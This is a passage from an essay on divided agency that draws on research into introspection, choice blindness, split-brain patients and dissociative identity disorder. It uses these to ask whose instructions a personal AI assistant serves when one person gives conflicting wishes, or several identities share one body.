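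This defence has limits. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people afraid of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while hearing a steady heartbeat they believed was their own. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were fake, but they didn't report being less afraid. Reports of feelings can therefore miss a change that shows in behaviour. The assistant may also need to know about causes. If Ana says she watches videos to relax, it might suggest music instead, but that won't work if she really stays up because nobody asks anything of her at that hour. The assistant should treat her explanation as a guess they can test together.

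People may also report more accurately with help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment with a guided interview after some choices. The experimenter gave the photograph back face down and spent at least 15 minutes helping the participant relive the moment of choosing. The experimenter asked questions such as what the participant had looked at first and what had happened next, rather than asking "why?" When participants turned the photograph over, they detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%), compared with 16 of 48 (33%) without an interview.

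That is a large difference, but the interviewer knew which photographs were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the transcripts contain no hints about the faces. A more basic problem is that the interview made participants repeatedly picture the original face, which may have improved their memory of which face they chose without revealing what caused the choice. Even that would be useful to an assistant, because asking "what were you doing just before you opened the app?" may get a more accurate answer than asking "why do you stay up?"

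People who say what they want are sometimes making a resolution rather than reporting a desire. When Ana says at nine that she wants to be asleep by midnight, she may be resolving to do it, much as someone who says "I'll be there at six" is making a promise. If she stays up, she has broken the resolution, but she didn't necessarily misread her own mind. An AI that treated her resolutions as forecasts would count them as errors on seven nights out of ten. On Ainslie's account, a resolution can also change what she does by giving her more to lose if she lapses. The Swedish experiment offers a hint of this, since about half of the people whom the trick didn't influence gave their ideology or past votes as a reason for ignoring the false score.

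Another reason to listen to Ana, even when she describes herself inaccurately, is that speech is her main way of telling the assistant it has misunderstood her. She can explain that it has confused rest with laziness, which it couldn't learn from seeing a craving make her reach for her phone. If the assistant could dismiss her words as rationalizations, it could dismiss her complaints too, and nothing she said would count against its theory of what she really wants.

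### Choices, bodies and brains

The assistant could check what Ana says against other evidence, but each kind has gaps:

| Evidence | What it can add | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Plans, objections, and wishes for things not on offer | Influences she doesn't notice and wishes she won't admit |
| Choices | What she does when something is at stake | Options she never had, and whether she acted from desire or habit |
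| Bodily signs | Surprise or stress that she doesn't mention | What the reaction is about and what she wants done |
| Brain data | Processes that neither speech nor behaviour reveals | Whether a signal is a wish, a prediction or a worry |

The effect in the stocking study makes choices no more reliable than speech as evidence of what people want. An observer who recorded only the choices would have concluded that people valued the right-hand pair most. Ana may likewise pick a video because it is at the top of the screen. This is one way people can spend hours on a platform and still say it leaves them dissatisfied.

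Bodily signs can reveal something a person keeps to herself. Grassi and colleagues found that participants' pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, even when they didn't report the swap at the time. From pupil size alone, the researchers could tell swaps from ordinary trials 65.5% of the time. But they couldn't predict which swaps people would report, and a widened pupil didn't show whether someone minded. Rieznik and colleagues found another indirect sign in people's confidence, which was lower for altered answers even when they hadn't detected the change.

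Brain data has a similar limitation. According to Grassi and colleagues, a recent scanning study found that swaps activated areas involved in surprise and error monitoring. A scan of Ana at 11:30 might show the same kind of conflict, but someone would still have to ask her what she wanted to do about it.

### Evidence and authority

Speech differs from the other kinds of evidence because people also use it to decide what happens to them. A surgeon may treat a patient's theory about what causes her pain as evidence and reject it, but has to respect her decision to refuse an operation, even if her reasons are poor.

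Ana often makes a request and a claim about herself in the same sentence. At 11:30 she says, "Lift the block, I won't be able to sleep anyway." If the assistant's records show that she usually falls asleep within ten minutes of going to bed, it has good reason to doubt the claim. That doesn't entitle it to ignore the request, because the phone and the evening are hers. It can obey her without concluding that she wants videos more than sleep. It could lift the block, remember that she probably wanted the sleep more, and not recommend a new series the next day.

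Choice blindness matters for authority as well as evidence. If people accept altered versions of their own answers, an assistant could gradually replace Ana's instructions with its paraphrases and still have her agreement at every step. So it should keep her exact words and let her see them.

If speech had this authority, the assistant couldn't keep the block on merely because Ana's pupils or a brain scan suggested that she wanted sleep. But she spoke both instructions, so this rule wouldn't settle which one to follow. She gave the first at nine in the morning, after thinking about the week ahead, and the second at 11:30, with the next episode in front of her. Anyone who thinks the morning instruction should win needs to explain why thinking something over gives a person more authority over her later self.

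## Does a split-brain patient contain one person or two?

Ana can put both of her wishes into words, but in some people who have had a rare operation for epilepsy, one half of the brain can understand a question and guide a hand to the answer but can't speak. An assistant that took only spoken orders might never learn what that half would choose. These split-brain patients are also the best place to look for a part that acts on information the rest of the person lacks, which would be better evidence for a separate agent than Ana's behavior at 11:30.

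### Reaching one half of the brain

The corpus callosum is a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. In severe epilepsy, a seizure that starts in one hemisphere can spread to the other and make the person pass out. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum to stop the spread. *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* (Schechter, 2018) recounts that the first patients, around 1940, seemed hardly changed, and that one neurophysiologist joked that the corpus callosum's only function was to spread seizures. Surgeons revived the operation in the 1960s, but *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports that it is now a last resort, used in a few parts of the world.

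Doctors nearly missed the effects a second time. A psychologist asked Bill Jenkins, the first of the 1960s patients, to copy patterns with coloured blocks, and he failed. Two researchers who knew about similar operations on animals suggested that he use one hand at a time. He did well with his left hand alone. The psychologist then insisted on going back to both hands, because people normally took the test that way.

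Later experiments controlled more carefully which hemisphere received information. The patient looks at a dot in the middle of a screen, and a word or picture appears to one side for about a tenth of a second, too briefly for the eyes to move to it. Anything to the left of the dot goes to the right hemisphere, and vice versa. Touch is also crossed, so signals from the left hand go to the right hemisphere, which also has the main control of that hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere can produce speech.

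Roger Sperry, who won a Nobel Prize partly for this research, flashed a dollar sign on the left and a question mark on the right. The patient said he had seen a question mark. Then, with his eyes closed, he used his left hand to draw what he had seen. He drew a dollar sign, but said without hesitation that he had drawn a question mark.

Schechter points out that we can describe this in two ways. We can say that signals from the dollar sign reached the hemisphere that guides the left hand but not the one that produces speech. Or we can say that the right hemisphere saw the dollar sign and the left hemisphere didn't know what the right one had drawn. The second description treats each hemisphere as someone who sees and knows things, which is the point in dispute.

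### What the silent half can do

The right hemisphere could do much more than draw. *Some effects of disconnecting the cerebral hemispheres* (Sperry, 1981) reports that patients could use it to find an object by touch from a description such as "a measuring instrument". They could also use it to pick out photographs of themselves and their families, and to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to what they saw. It even seemed to understand the need for fire and theft insurance.

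None of this shows that the two halves want different things. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued that a split brain isn't a split mind unless each half has its own way of valuing things and setting goals. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) thought they had found a patient who met this standard: P.S., a boy whose right hemisphere couldn't speak but could spell. They asked him questions aloud, leaving out the key words, and flashed those words to his right hemisphere. He answered by arranging Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand, and could not say which words had appeared.

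When the full question was "Who are you?", he spelled "Paul", his own name. He named his girlfriend as his favourite girl and correctly answered that the next day was Sunday. When the question was what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race". He often said aloud that he would be a draftsman, including shortly after the test.

This is the most famous evidence that two hemispheres can have different ambitions, but it rests on one trial with the right hemisphere, and the two questions differed. He spelled his answer when asked what he would pick if he could choose, and spoke his answer when asked what he would like to do for a living. Many boys with undivided brains would also answer "racing driver" to the first question and something more sensible to the second.

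Word ratings gave a fairer comparison. P.S. rated 16 words by pointing to a number from 1 for "good" to 7 for "bad", and his right hemisphere's ratings were consistently closer to "bad" than his left's. A month later, with a different scale and mostly different words, the hemispheres agreed exactly on 12 out of 16. P.S. was aggressive and hard to manage on the first day and calm on the second. LeDoux and colleagues suggest that the disagreement made him anxious. With only two days to compare, it is just as possible that a bad day affected both his behaviour and his ratings. LeDoux and colleagues also warn that P.S. was a special case, because no other split-brain patient had shown so much language in the right hemisphere.

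### Why the shovel?

Michael Gazzaniga, who began this work as Sperry's student, is best known for a trial that Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* describes. The experimenter showed a picture of a chicken's foot to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. The patient then chose matching cards from a set that both hemispheres could see. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. When the experimenter asked why he had chosen the shovel, the patient answered at once that you need one to clean out a chicken shed.

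Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, a process that makes up explanations for whatever the person does, even when it has no information about the cause. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent example. A patient called TJ tried to copy block patterns with her right hand and couldn't even form a square. She said something was wrong with her eyesight, but then she switched to her left hand and quickly copied five of six patterns.

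The stocking experiment showed that ordinary people also explain their choices without knowing the causes. The shovel trial is a clearer case because the experimenter knew exactly what information the speaking hemisphere lacked. But the interpreter doesn't always produce an explanation. Schechter notes that patients who see the dollar sign they have drawn may say they don't know why they drew it, or that it was a mistake.

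### Hands at cross purposes

In daily life, the most visible sign of division is a disobedient left hand. It may unbutton a shirt while the right hand is buttoning it, push away a newspaper the patient is reading, or, in a supermarket, take things the patient doesn't mean to buy. Patients know the hand is theirs, but say it won't do what they want.

These conflicts are worst in the first days, weeks or months after surgery. A psychology textbook from Macmillan Learning (2024) says only a few patients had the problem, and only for a time. But Schechter reports that some "trouble with the left hand" is the one striking symptom patients often keep complaining about. Otherwise they seem remarkably normal. Sperry thought that six months to a year after the operation, a patient could go through a conversation or a routine medical examination without anyone noticing anything unusual. Patients also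 say they feel unchanged, though that report comes from the half of the brain that can talk.

A hand that unbuttons a shirt could be carrying out a plan to undress, or it could just be responding to the feel of a button, much as Ana's thumb goes to the video app out of habit. Evidence of a second agent would have to show the left hand pursuing the same aim in different ways.

### Split perception, one perceiver?

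According to the textbook account, patients can respond to things on the left only with the left hand, and to things on the right only with the right hand or in speech. In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017), Pinto, Neville and colleagues tested this in two patients whose surgery had completely cut the corpus callosum. Neither could compare pictures on opposite sides of the screen, so perception did seem to be split. But whichever side something appeared on, both patients could report that it was there, and could identify and locate it well above chance, using either hand or speech. This was also true of answers they were confident in, and Pinto and colleagues took that confidence as a sign that the patients were conscious of what they saw. They concluded that the surgery splits perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

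*Unifying control over the body* (2018), by Volz, Hillyard and colleagues including Gazzaniga, offers three other explanations. One is that each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side. The paper describes a patient who saw "hot" with one hemisphere and "dog" with the other. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog. Apparently the same hand drew one picture for each hemisphere, and nothing combined the two words.

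Another explanation is that rough information about location crosses through deeper parts of the brain, which the surgeon leaves intact. If so, this route is slow. *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy*, which combines 50 years of patient data, estimates that patients take 36 to 61 milliseconds longer to respond to a flash with the hand on the opposite side than with the hand on the same side. The delay is shorter in healthy people, which suggests that the hemispheres need the corpus callosum to communicate quickly.

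The third is cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up the other's answer from a bodily signal, such as a tiny movement of the eyes or face. A patient called L.B. could name numbers from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took longer for larger numbers. He admitted that he counted silently until one number "stood out". Such a delay would reveal cross-cueing, but Volz and colleagues complain that Pinto's group didn't report response times for the spoken answers.

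The behavior of a patient known as Joe in a guessing game also fits both the one-person and two-person accounts. After a digit appeared on his left, he guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he got it right. That looks like two agents communicating, but de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Split-Brain* that he could have been one agent who knew the number and had trouble finding the word for it.

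Their review brought together researchers from both camps, who agreed that the evidence can't yet settle the matter. They propose asking patients to choose one of four options by imagining something specific, so that a scanner could read each hemisphere's choice at the same time. Two independent agents choosing at random would agree only about five times in 20. The test would work less well if the options were jobs or foods, because two agents who had shared a life would probably like many of the same things.

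### One centimetre of fibres

Bekir and colleagues have since tested four new patients. Three had a completely cut corpus callosum. In the fourth, BT, the surgeon had stopped early because of a problem with an artery, leaving about a centimetre intact at the back. In the touch test, the experimenter touched a finger and the patient showed which one, with either the same hand or the other. In the visual test, the patient said how many fingers the experimenter was holding up on one side.

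| Patient | Corpus callosum | Touch, same hand | Touch, other hand | Fingers on the right | Fingers on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The three fully split patients showed the classic pattern, which counts against Pinto's claim that control of the body stays unified. There were few trials, but TJ's 4 out of 30 is hard to attribute to chance. However, these three were tested between six months and three years after surgery, whereas Pinto's patients were tested many years after theirs. Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we’re going to have to re-write the textbooks*, raises the possibility that the split is real but temporary. If patients slowly learn to pass information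 between the hemispheres, both research groups could be right about the people they tested.

Bekir and colleagues had expected BT's remaining fibres to carry only visual information, but he passed every test. His brain scans also looked like those of someone with an intact corpus callosum. BT is only one patient, and he may have recovered gradually, since nobody tested him until almost six years after his surgery. Still, his case suggests that unity doesn't decline in proportion to the amount of tissue lost.

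### Counting minds and counting persons

Philosophers argued about divided brains long before anyone could test their claims. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner predicted that cutting the corpus callosum would turn one self into two. William McDougall disagreed so strongly that he asked a colleague to cut his own if he ever became incurably ill, expecting his consciousness to stay whole.

In 1971, Thomas Nagel considered whether a split-brain patient has one mind, two minds, or one that becomes two during experiments. He found every answer unacceptable, and he is now associated with the view that these patients have no whole number of minds. This view fits the evidence that some information crosses between the hemispheres and some doesn't. Sperry found, for example, that emotions spread to both hemispheres even when information about the picture that caused them stayed in one. A related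 view is that a patient can have two minds that share some of their experiences.

Schechter thinks the puzzle comes from three claims that can't all be true: a split-brain patient has two minds, a split-brain patient is one person, and each person has exactly one mind. Most philosophers reject one of the first two, but she rejects the third. In her view, each hemisphere supports its own thinker, and the two affect each other mostly from outside, as when the left hemisphere learns about a drawing by looking at it. But neither thinker recognises the other or can tell itself apart from it. With the Scrabble letters, P.S. gave the name Paul, which he would also have given aloud. Schechter counts the two thinkers as parts of one person because they can't think of themselves as "me" and "you", as two flatmates can. She applies this view to P.S. and a few others, but doubts that it is true of every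 patient.

Those who believe in a single consciousness can explain the same behaviour differently. De Haan and colleagues compare the patient to someone watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync, where one viewer has all the experiences even though they don't fit together. *Visual integration across fixation*, a study of another patient, gives this some support. He was very bad at matching pictures across the two sides, but he could combine information from both when the task forced him to go slowly, one step at a time. Defenders of two minds could answer that going slowly gives cross-cueing time to work.

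### An assistant that only listens

Suppose P.S. grows up and asks an assistant to book him some training. It asks what he wants to be, he says "a draftsman", and it books a drafting course. When Ana gives conflicting orders, the assistant can at least tell there is a problem, but P.S. gives it one clear order. Asking him to confirm wouldn't help, because the same hemisphere would answer. Asking for his reasons could make things worse, since he might fluently explain a choice that the other hemisphere didn't share.

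Other rules for choosing whom to obey do no better. Favouring the earlier or the later instruction would make sense if the parts took turns, but both hemispheres are awake at the same time. An assistant that learns from behaviour has to decide which hand made each purchase. Giving each part a vote requires knowing how many parts there are, and people who have studied these patients for decades disagree about that. On Schechter's answer, the assistant works for one client, who owns the money and will have to attend the course, but the assistant still can't tell from this which course he wants.

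The assistant could let him answer by hand as well. Sperry's patients used a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and P.S. could spell. At home, though, both hemispheres would see the question and either might move the hand, so the assistant couldn't be sure which one had answered. Watching for repeated trouble would be more sensible. If his left hand kept closing the booking page, the assistant could wait and ask again another day before paying. Because emotions cross between the hemispheres, it should also take notice if he says he feels uneasy about the course and can't say why.

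### What this tells us about undivided brains

In 1844 the physician Arthur Wigan argued that everyone has two minds, partly because some people had lost nearly a whole hemisphere and carried on reasonably well. Schechter denies that finding two minds after the corpus callosum is cut would show that they were there all along, and Sperry cautioned that the hemispheres of a normal brain seem to work closely together as a unit.

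The patients are also an unusual group. Myers (1984) thought they probably represented normal brains, since both hemispheres worked and had developed before the surgery, but acknowledged worries about the small number of patients and their long histories of epilepsy. P.S. had seizures on the left side of his brain at the age of two, which may be why his right hemisphere could spell. Researchers can't check their conclusions on healthy volunteers because they have no way to isolate such large parts of a healthy brain, as the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) explains.

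Ana's corpus callosum is intact. If a centimetre of it was enough for BT, hers should easily give both hemispheres the same facts about the time, the meeting and the next episode. She also gives both instructions aloud, and in most people all speech comes from the left hemisphere. So these experiments give no reason to think that her wish for sleep is in one half of her brain and her wish for videos in the other.

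## Who speaks for a person with dissociative identity disorder?

Unlike P.S.'s right hemisphere, which needed Scrabble letters to express what it wanted, each part of a person with dissociative identity disorder (DID) can usually speak for itself, often under its own name. Psychiatrists diagnose DID, formerly called multiple personality disorder, when someone has two or more distinct identity states, disruptions in behaviour and sense of self, and memory gaps that go beyond ordinary forgetting.

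Bachrach and Huntjens (2025), in *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID*, put the rate of dissociative identity disorder at 1.5% of American adults in any one year and about 5% of people in psychiatric care. At the 1.5% rate, an assistant with a million adult users in the United States would have about 15,000 with the disorder. But estimates range from 0.4% to 14% depending on the group, and *Revisiting False-Positive and Imitated Dissociative Identity Disorder* notes that rates were lower in European studies and in studies that used diagnostic interviews with psychiatric inpatients.

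### Trauma or suggestion?

According to the trauma model, a child who suffers severe, long-lasting abuse may cope by cutting herself off from the experience. In one version of the model, her personality divides into parts that run her daily life and can't remember the abuse, and other parts that keep reliving it.

According to the sociocognitive model, films, websites and suggestive therapists lead people to believe that they contain several selves. A therapist might treat a patient's changing moods as different identities, or tell a patient who remembers no abuse that she must have repressed it. Supporters of this model don't deny that patients are ill.

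Neither the trauma model nor the sociocognitive model has decisive evidence. Most patients say their symptoms began between the ages of five and eight, but nobody has followed children over time to see who develops the disorder. Trauma researchers therefore depend on what adults remember, and suggestive therapy can produce false memories. Against the sociocognitive model, Reinders, Willemsen and colleagues object in *Fact or Factitious?* (2012) that nobody has shown that suggestion can create the full disorder and sustain it for years. The two models have also moved closer together. Both now allow for inherited vulnerability and troubled families, and newer versions of the sociocognitive model accept that patients may have suffered trauma, without assuming that it caused the disorder.

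### Do the identities share memories?

If each identity had its own memories, it could act on information that the others lacked, as each hemisphere of a split-brain patient can. Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, tested whether identities have separate memories in nine patients. Each patient chose one identity that remembered a traumatic past and one that didn't. Both identities answered questions about things like their favourite food, hobbies and friends.

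Two weeks later, the identity without the trauma memories learned three unrelated words, such as "pancakes". It then had to press "yes" when one of those words appeared and "no" for anything else. Some of the other words were answers the trauma identity had given, which this identity said it didn't know. People are slower to press "no" to a word that means something to them. The patients took about 26 milliseconds longer to reject the other identity's answers than to reject irrelevant words, nearly as long as the 30-millisecond delay for their own answers. Amateur actors pretending to have DID and trying to hide what they recognised also slowed by 26 milliseconds.

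There were only nine patients, and the delay for their own answers wasn't statistically reliable, so the test may not have worked as well on them as on the other groups. A memory can also slow someone's finger even if she can't recall it. Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, therefore asked people directly what they remembered. One identity heard one of two stories, about a visit to a park or an evening at home, and another identity heard the other. About 45 minutes later, the first identity tried to recall both stories and to pick out sentences from them.

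| Group | Recognised from own or first story | Recalled from the other story | Recognised from the other story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 patients | 67% | 8% | 35% |
| 14 actors simulating DID | 83% | 0% | 1% |
| 21 people who heard only one story | 86% | 0% | 2% |
| 20 people who heard both | 84% | 56% | 88% |

The patients recognised far more of the other identity's story than people who had never heard it, so no complete barrier separated the two identities. But they recognised only about half as much of it as of their own. Bachrach and Huntjens suggest that beliefs about memory explain the reported amnesia. A patient who fears that remembering will make her lose control may not search her memory, even though it works normally. A partial barrier would also fit the figures in the table. Huntjens helped to write both experiments and the review, so a replication by researchers on the other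 side of the dispute would be useful.

### Patients and people playing a part

Patients whose identities share memories aren't necessarily acting. Reinders and colleagues scanned the brains of 11 patients, along with those of 18 healthy women who were told to act out two identities. Ten of the healthy women were highly prone to fantasy. Everyone listened to a neutral memory and a traumatic one in each identity. The patients' heart rates and brain activity depended on which identity was listening, in ways that neither the fantasy-prone women nor the other healthy women reproduced.

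Reinders and colleagues concluded that DID doesn't have a sociocultural origin. That goes too far, because the sociocognitive model concerns beliefs that someone may have held for years, and the healthy women who simulated DID on instruction didn't hold them. These women also reported no history of trauma, so trauma itself could account for some of the difference between them and the patients.

In *Overt and covert processing of self-relevance information in dissociative identity disorder*, Strouza, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) used a better comparison. They scanned 14 patients, 14 actors, 14 people with post-traumatic stress disorder and 14 healthy people as each person judged words chosen for them. The patients responded more slowly than the actors, and more slowly than the other two groups combined. Strouza and colleagues take this as a sign that patients avoid thinking about trauma,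 although in their methods section they treat faster responses as the sign of avoidance. They also report many brain differences without correcting for the number of comparisons, which makes false positives more likely.

Together, the experiments suggest that patients aren't simply acting and that their identities aren't completely separate. A patient can sincerely experience a memory as somebody else's and still recognise it.

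### Who is guilty?

Courts have had to decide which identity counts when someone with DID commits a crime. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke (2001), in *Criminal Law and Multiple Personality Disorder*, describe the case of Robin Grimsley, who drove after drinking. She said that news of a lump in her breast had brought out another identity, Jennifer, and that Robin didn't know what Jennifer was doing and couldn't control her. The court convicted Grimsley. It reasoned that only one person had been driving, and that whichever identity was in control had been conscious and acting voluntarily.

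An appeals court took a different view in the case of Denny-Shaffer, a woman who disguised herself as a medical student and took a newborn baby from a hospital. It ruled that the trial court should have considered evidence that her main identity was unaware of the kidnapping, and sent the case back. In a third case, Rodrigues, the court said that each identity needed its own examination, but it didn't explain what should happen if some were guilty and others innocent.

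The legal scholar Elyn Saks proposed that a person with DID isn't responsible unless every identity took part in the crime or could have prevented it and didn't. Here is how the four rules would apply if Jennifer knew what she was doing and Robin didn't:

| Rule | Whose state of mind counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grimsley | The identity in control | Responsible |
| Denny-Shaffer | The main identity | A possible insanity defence |
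| Rodrigues | Every identity, examined separately | Unclear |
| Saks | Every identity | Not responsible, unless Robin could have stopped Jennifer |

Atkins (2022) writes in *Does Someone with Dissociative Identity Disorder Have Agency* that insanity defences based on DID rarely succeed. MDedge's *Dissociative identity disorder* summarises a 1980 murder case in which the court held that having several personalities doesn't necessarily excuse a defendant. The memory experiments give courts some reason to doubt a claim of complete amnesia. But they don't show that Robin could have stopped Jennifer from driving, and that question matters more under Saks's rule.

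### One person or several?

Saks argued that some identities may be persons in their own right because they meet all of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's criteria for personhood, which include rationality, language and self-consciousness. If two identities, Robin and Jennifer, are separate persons, then punishing Robin for Jennifer's crime punishes an innocent person.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke reply that these criteria distinguish people from plants and animals but can't distinguish one person from another. An ordinary man in a particular mood is also rational, self-conscious and able to talk, but his mood isn't an extra person. They think sharing a brain and some memories is enough to make two identities one person. Robin and Jennifer both remember hearing about the lump, and probably events from childhood, before the disorder began.

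This is a good reply to the claim that Robin and Jennifer are two people, but Saks also had an argument that doesn't depend on that claim. If a person is deeply divided, her crime may not represent her as a whole, and the law already excuses sleepwalkers. The comparison with sleepwalkers is weaker for Jennifer, who was awake and knew what she was doing. The argument could also excuse too much, because what Ana does at 11:30 doesn't represent all of her either.

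In *The Unity and disunity of agency*, Kennett and Matthews describe the view that effective agency requires unity of purpose. People need it at any one time so that their motives don't conflict, and over time because much of what they do makes sense only as part of a longer plan. If this view is right, someone with DID can be one person whose agency is badly damaged. Atkins reports that some experts similarly excuse people with DID because they see them as single individuals whose disorder deprives them of self-control. Deciding that someone with DID is one person therefore doesn't settle whether she is responsible for what she does.

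The philosopher Stephen Braude argues that a single subject underlies all the identities. On his account, people with DID have an unusual capacity for dissociation and create another identity to undergo pain in their place. Something must recognise the need for a new identity and supply one that fits, which is hard to explain if nothing connects the identities. According to Metapsychology's review *Divided Minds and Successive Selves*, the philosopher Jennifer Radden takes a middle position in her book, treating the selves as separate agents without calling them different people.

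### People who describe themselves as plural

Some people say they contain several selves and don't regard this as an illness. Ribáry, Lajtai and colleagues (2017), in *Multiplicity*, interviewed six of them, only one of whom had a diagnosis of DID. The researchers had also planned to use questionnaires, but people tended to refuse, saying that each self had a different age, gender and way of behaving, and that an average would be misleading.

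One woman compared her life to "having tenants", some of whom she got on with better than others. Another listed 28 members in a spreadsheet and had a 15-page constitution that all of them had to sign. In a third group, a pagan member called Notarovych agreed to be brave in situations that frightened the others if they let her practise her religion. Most of the six people interviewed said they had some control over when they switched, and most remembered what happened while another self was in charge. The interviews lasted 23 to 70 minutes, and Ribáry and colleagues had no accounts from friends or relatives to compare them with.

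Notarovych had also sabotaged the medication doctors prescribed for the group, because it made her feel pushed down. This is a hard case for medical consent. Doctors normally ask whether a patient understands a treatment, can weigh its risks and can communicate a choice. Two identities could both pass this test and give opposite answers. A doctor can often wait until they agree, but if the patient needs treatment now, waiting is a decision to leave them untreated.

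Promises are less of a problem for the law than for the person who made them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke point out that a man whose personality changes completely after a religious conversion can still inherit from his grandfather and is still guilty of his earlier crimes. By the same reasoning, if one identity signs a lease, the landlord can expect rent from the person, whichever identity is in control when it is due. Landlords couldn't rely on leases if tenants could escape them by changing identity. This reasoning justifies protecting people who deal with someone with the disorder, but it doesn't show that the identity who signed had any right to commit the others.

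### One prescription, two instructions

Ribáry and colleagues also describe Sarah and Jamie, a sister and brother who share the body of a 23-year-old. They schedule which hours each of them gets, and each remembers what the other does. Jamie is transgender and wanted to take hormones, and they spent two years deciding. After six months on hormones the body began to change, which bothered Sarah, and Jamie stopped taking them for the time being.

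Suppose they had an AI assistant that reordered the prescription every month, and Jamie told it to continue while Sarah told it to stop.

If the assistant obeyed whoever was present, the result would depend on who was in control just before the pharmacy's deadline. Each would have a reason to break the schedule, and the body might get hormones in some months and not in others. The assistant would also have to know who was speaking. Sarah could claim to be Jamie, and their shared voice or password wouldn't distinguish them.

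An AI that obeyed whichever identity had been in control the most would stop switching between them, but somebody would have to choose the period to count. Sarah disappeared for six years after she was sexually assaulted at age 12. If she and Jamie shared the rest of their 23 years equally, Jamie has been in control for 14.5 years, or 63% of the time. Since Sarah came back, each has been in control half the time. Counting their whole life would let Jamie decide because Sarah was assaulted.

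Requiring agreement seems fairer, and it resembles Wentworth's committee, in which everyone has a veto. But the outcome depends on what needs agreement. Sarah can stop the treatment by herself if they have to agree to each new order, while Jamie can keep it going if the prescription renews automatically and they have to agree to cancel it. Doing nothing also favors Sarah, because without hormones the body stays closer to what she wants. In a group of 28, one member could block almost anything.

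The assistant could instead protect only the interests they share. Both presumably want the body to be healthy, so it could remind them about blood tests, keep an accurate record of side effects and warn them about dangerous combinations of drugs. It would leave the choice about hormones to them. This is the safest of the four rules when there is time to talk, but the assistant still wouldn't know what to do when the order is due.

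Sarah and Jamie handled the decision better than any of these rules would have if applied mechanically. They discussed it for a long time, tried the treatment and paused when one of them objected. An assistant could support that process by following whatever procedure they had agreed on and showing both of them the same record. If they had no agreement, it could let whoever is present make small, reversible choices, but ask both to agree before starting or resuming anything with permanent effects. Jamie could reasonably complain that this favours Sarah. The justification would be that a delay leaves the decision open, although a long enough delay would deny him the treatment.

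The assistant should also be careful about how it distinguishes between identities, because if the sociocognitive model is even partly right, giving each one its own account and asking who is speaking could strengthen the division. Bachrach and Huntjens describe a therapy that acknowledges patients' experience of separate identities but avoids treating them as separate people. An assistant could do something similar by using whatever name someone gives and never suggesting an identity that the person hasn't mentioned. Treatment may aim to merge the identities or to help them cooperate, and the way an assistant sets up accounts shouldn't favor either aim.

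### From DID to ordinary conflict

Observers can see someone with DID speak and act as different people at different times, but they can't directly see whether separate subagents cause this. A reader of Kaj Sotala's essays suggested studying DID as an extreme case in which a person's subagents are plainly visible. However, the memory experiments suggest that the different identities draw on much of the same information, so even a vivid sense of being separate is weak evidence of separate agents.

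In a newer model of DID, which Bachrach and Huntjens favour, everyone has modes, or temporary combinations of feeling, thought and behaviour. People with DID switch between modes more abruptly and experience them as different selves. In one study, people with DID had similar scores on harmful personality traits and beliefs to people with borderline or avoidant personality disorder. Under this model, Ana could be in different modes at nine in the morning and 11:30 at night and still be one person.

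Even so, Ana's situation isn't a mild form of DID. She says "I" when she sets the block and when she asks to lift it, and she remembers doing both. Nobody would let her out of a contract because she signed it late at night. Her assistant can remind her of the morning's reasons and expect her to recognise them as her own, which it couldn't count on with Robin and Jennifer.

But shared memories don't give someone a single set of preferences. Sarah and Jamie share all their memories and still want different bodies. Ana could likewise remember exactly why she set the block, accept that the reasons were hers, and still want it lifted.

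## Does the reflective part have authority over the others?

Many people would say that Ana's assistant should keep the block on, even if she now wants it lifted, because she asked for it after thinking about how she wants to live. On this view, an AI should serve whatever a person endorses on reflection. Why should thinking a wish over give it authority over her other wishes? The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known answer.

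### Desires about desires

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Ana has a first-order desire to watch videos, and she may also have a second-order desire to stop wanting them. People can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts, for example, might want to crave their drug so that he can understand them, but not want to take it. An addict who hates his addiction, by contrast, wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does. Frankfurt calls this kind of desire a second-order volition and considers having such volitions essential to being a person.

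He compares this man with another addict who has the same cravings but doesn't care which of his desires wins. Both take the drug every time. But the first man has taken a side, so he can truthfully say that the craving moves him against his will, even though the craving is his own.

At nine in the morning, Ana sides with one of her desires. But at 11:30 she may wish she were someone who could enjoy an evening without worrying about the next day, and that is also a second-order desire. Frankfurt accepts that such desires can conflict. He thinks someone who can't resolve the conflict is in danger of having no second-order volition, which would leave the assistant with nothing to serve.

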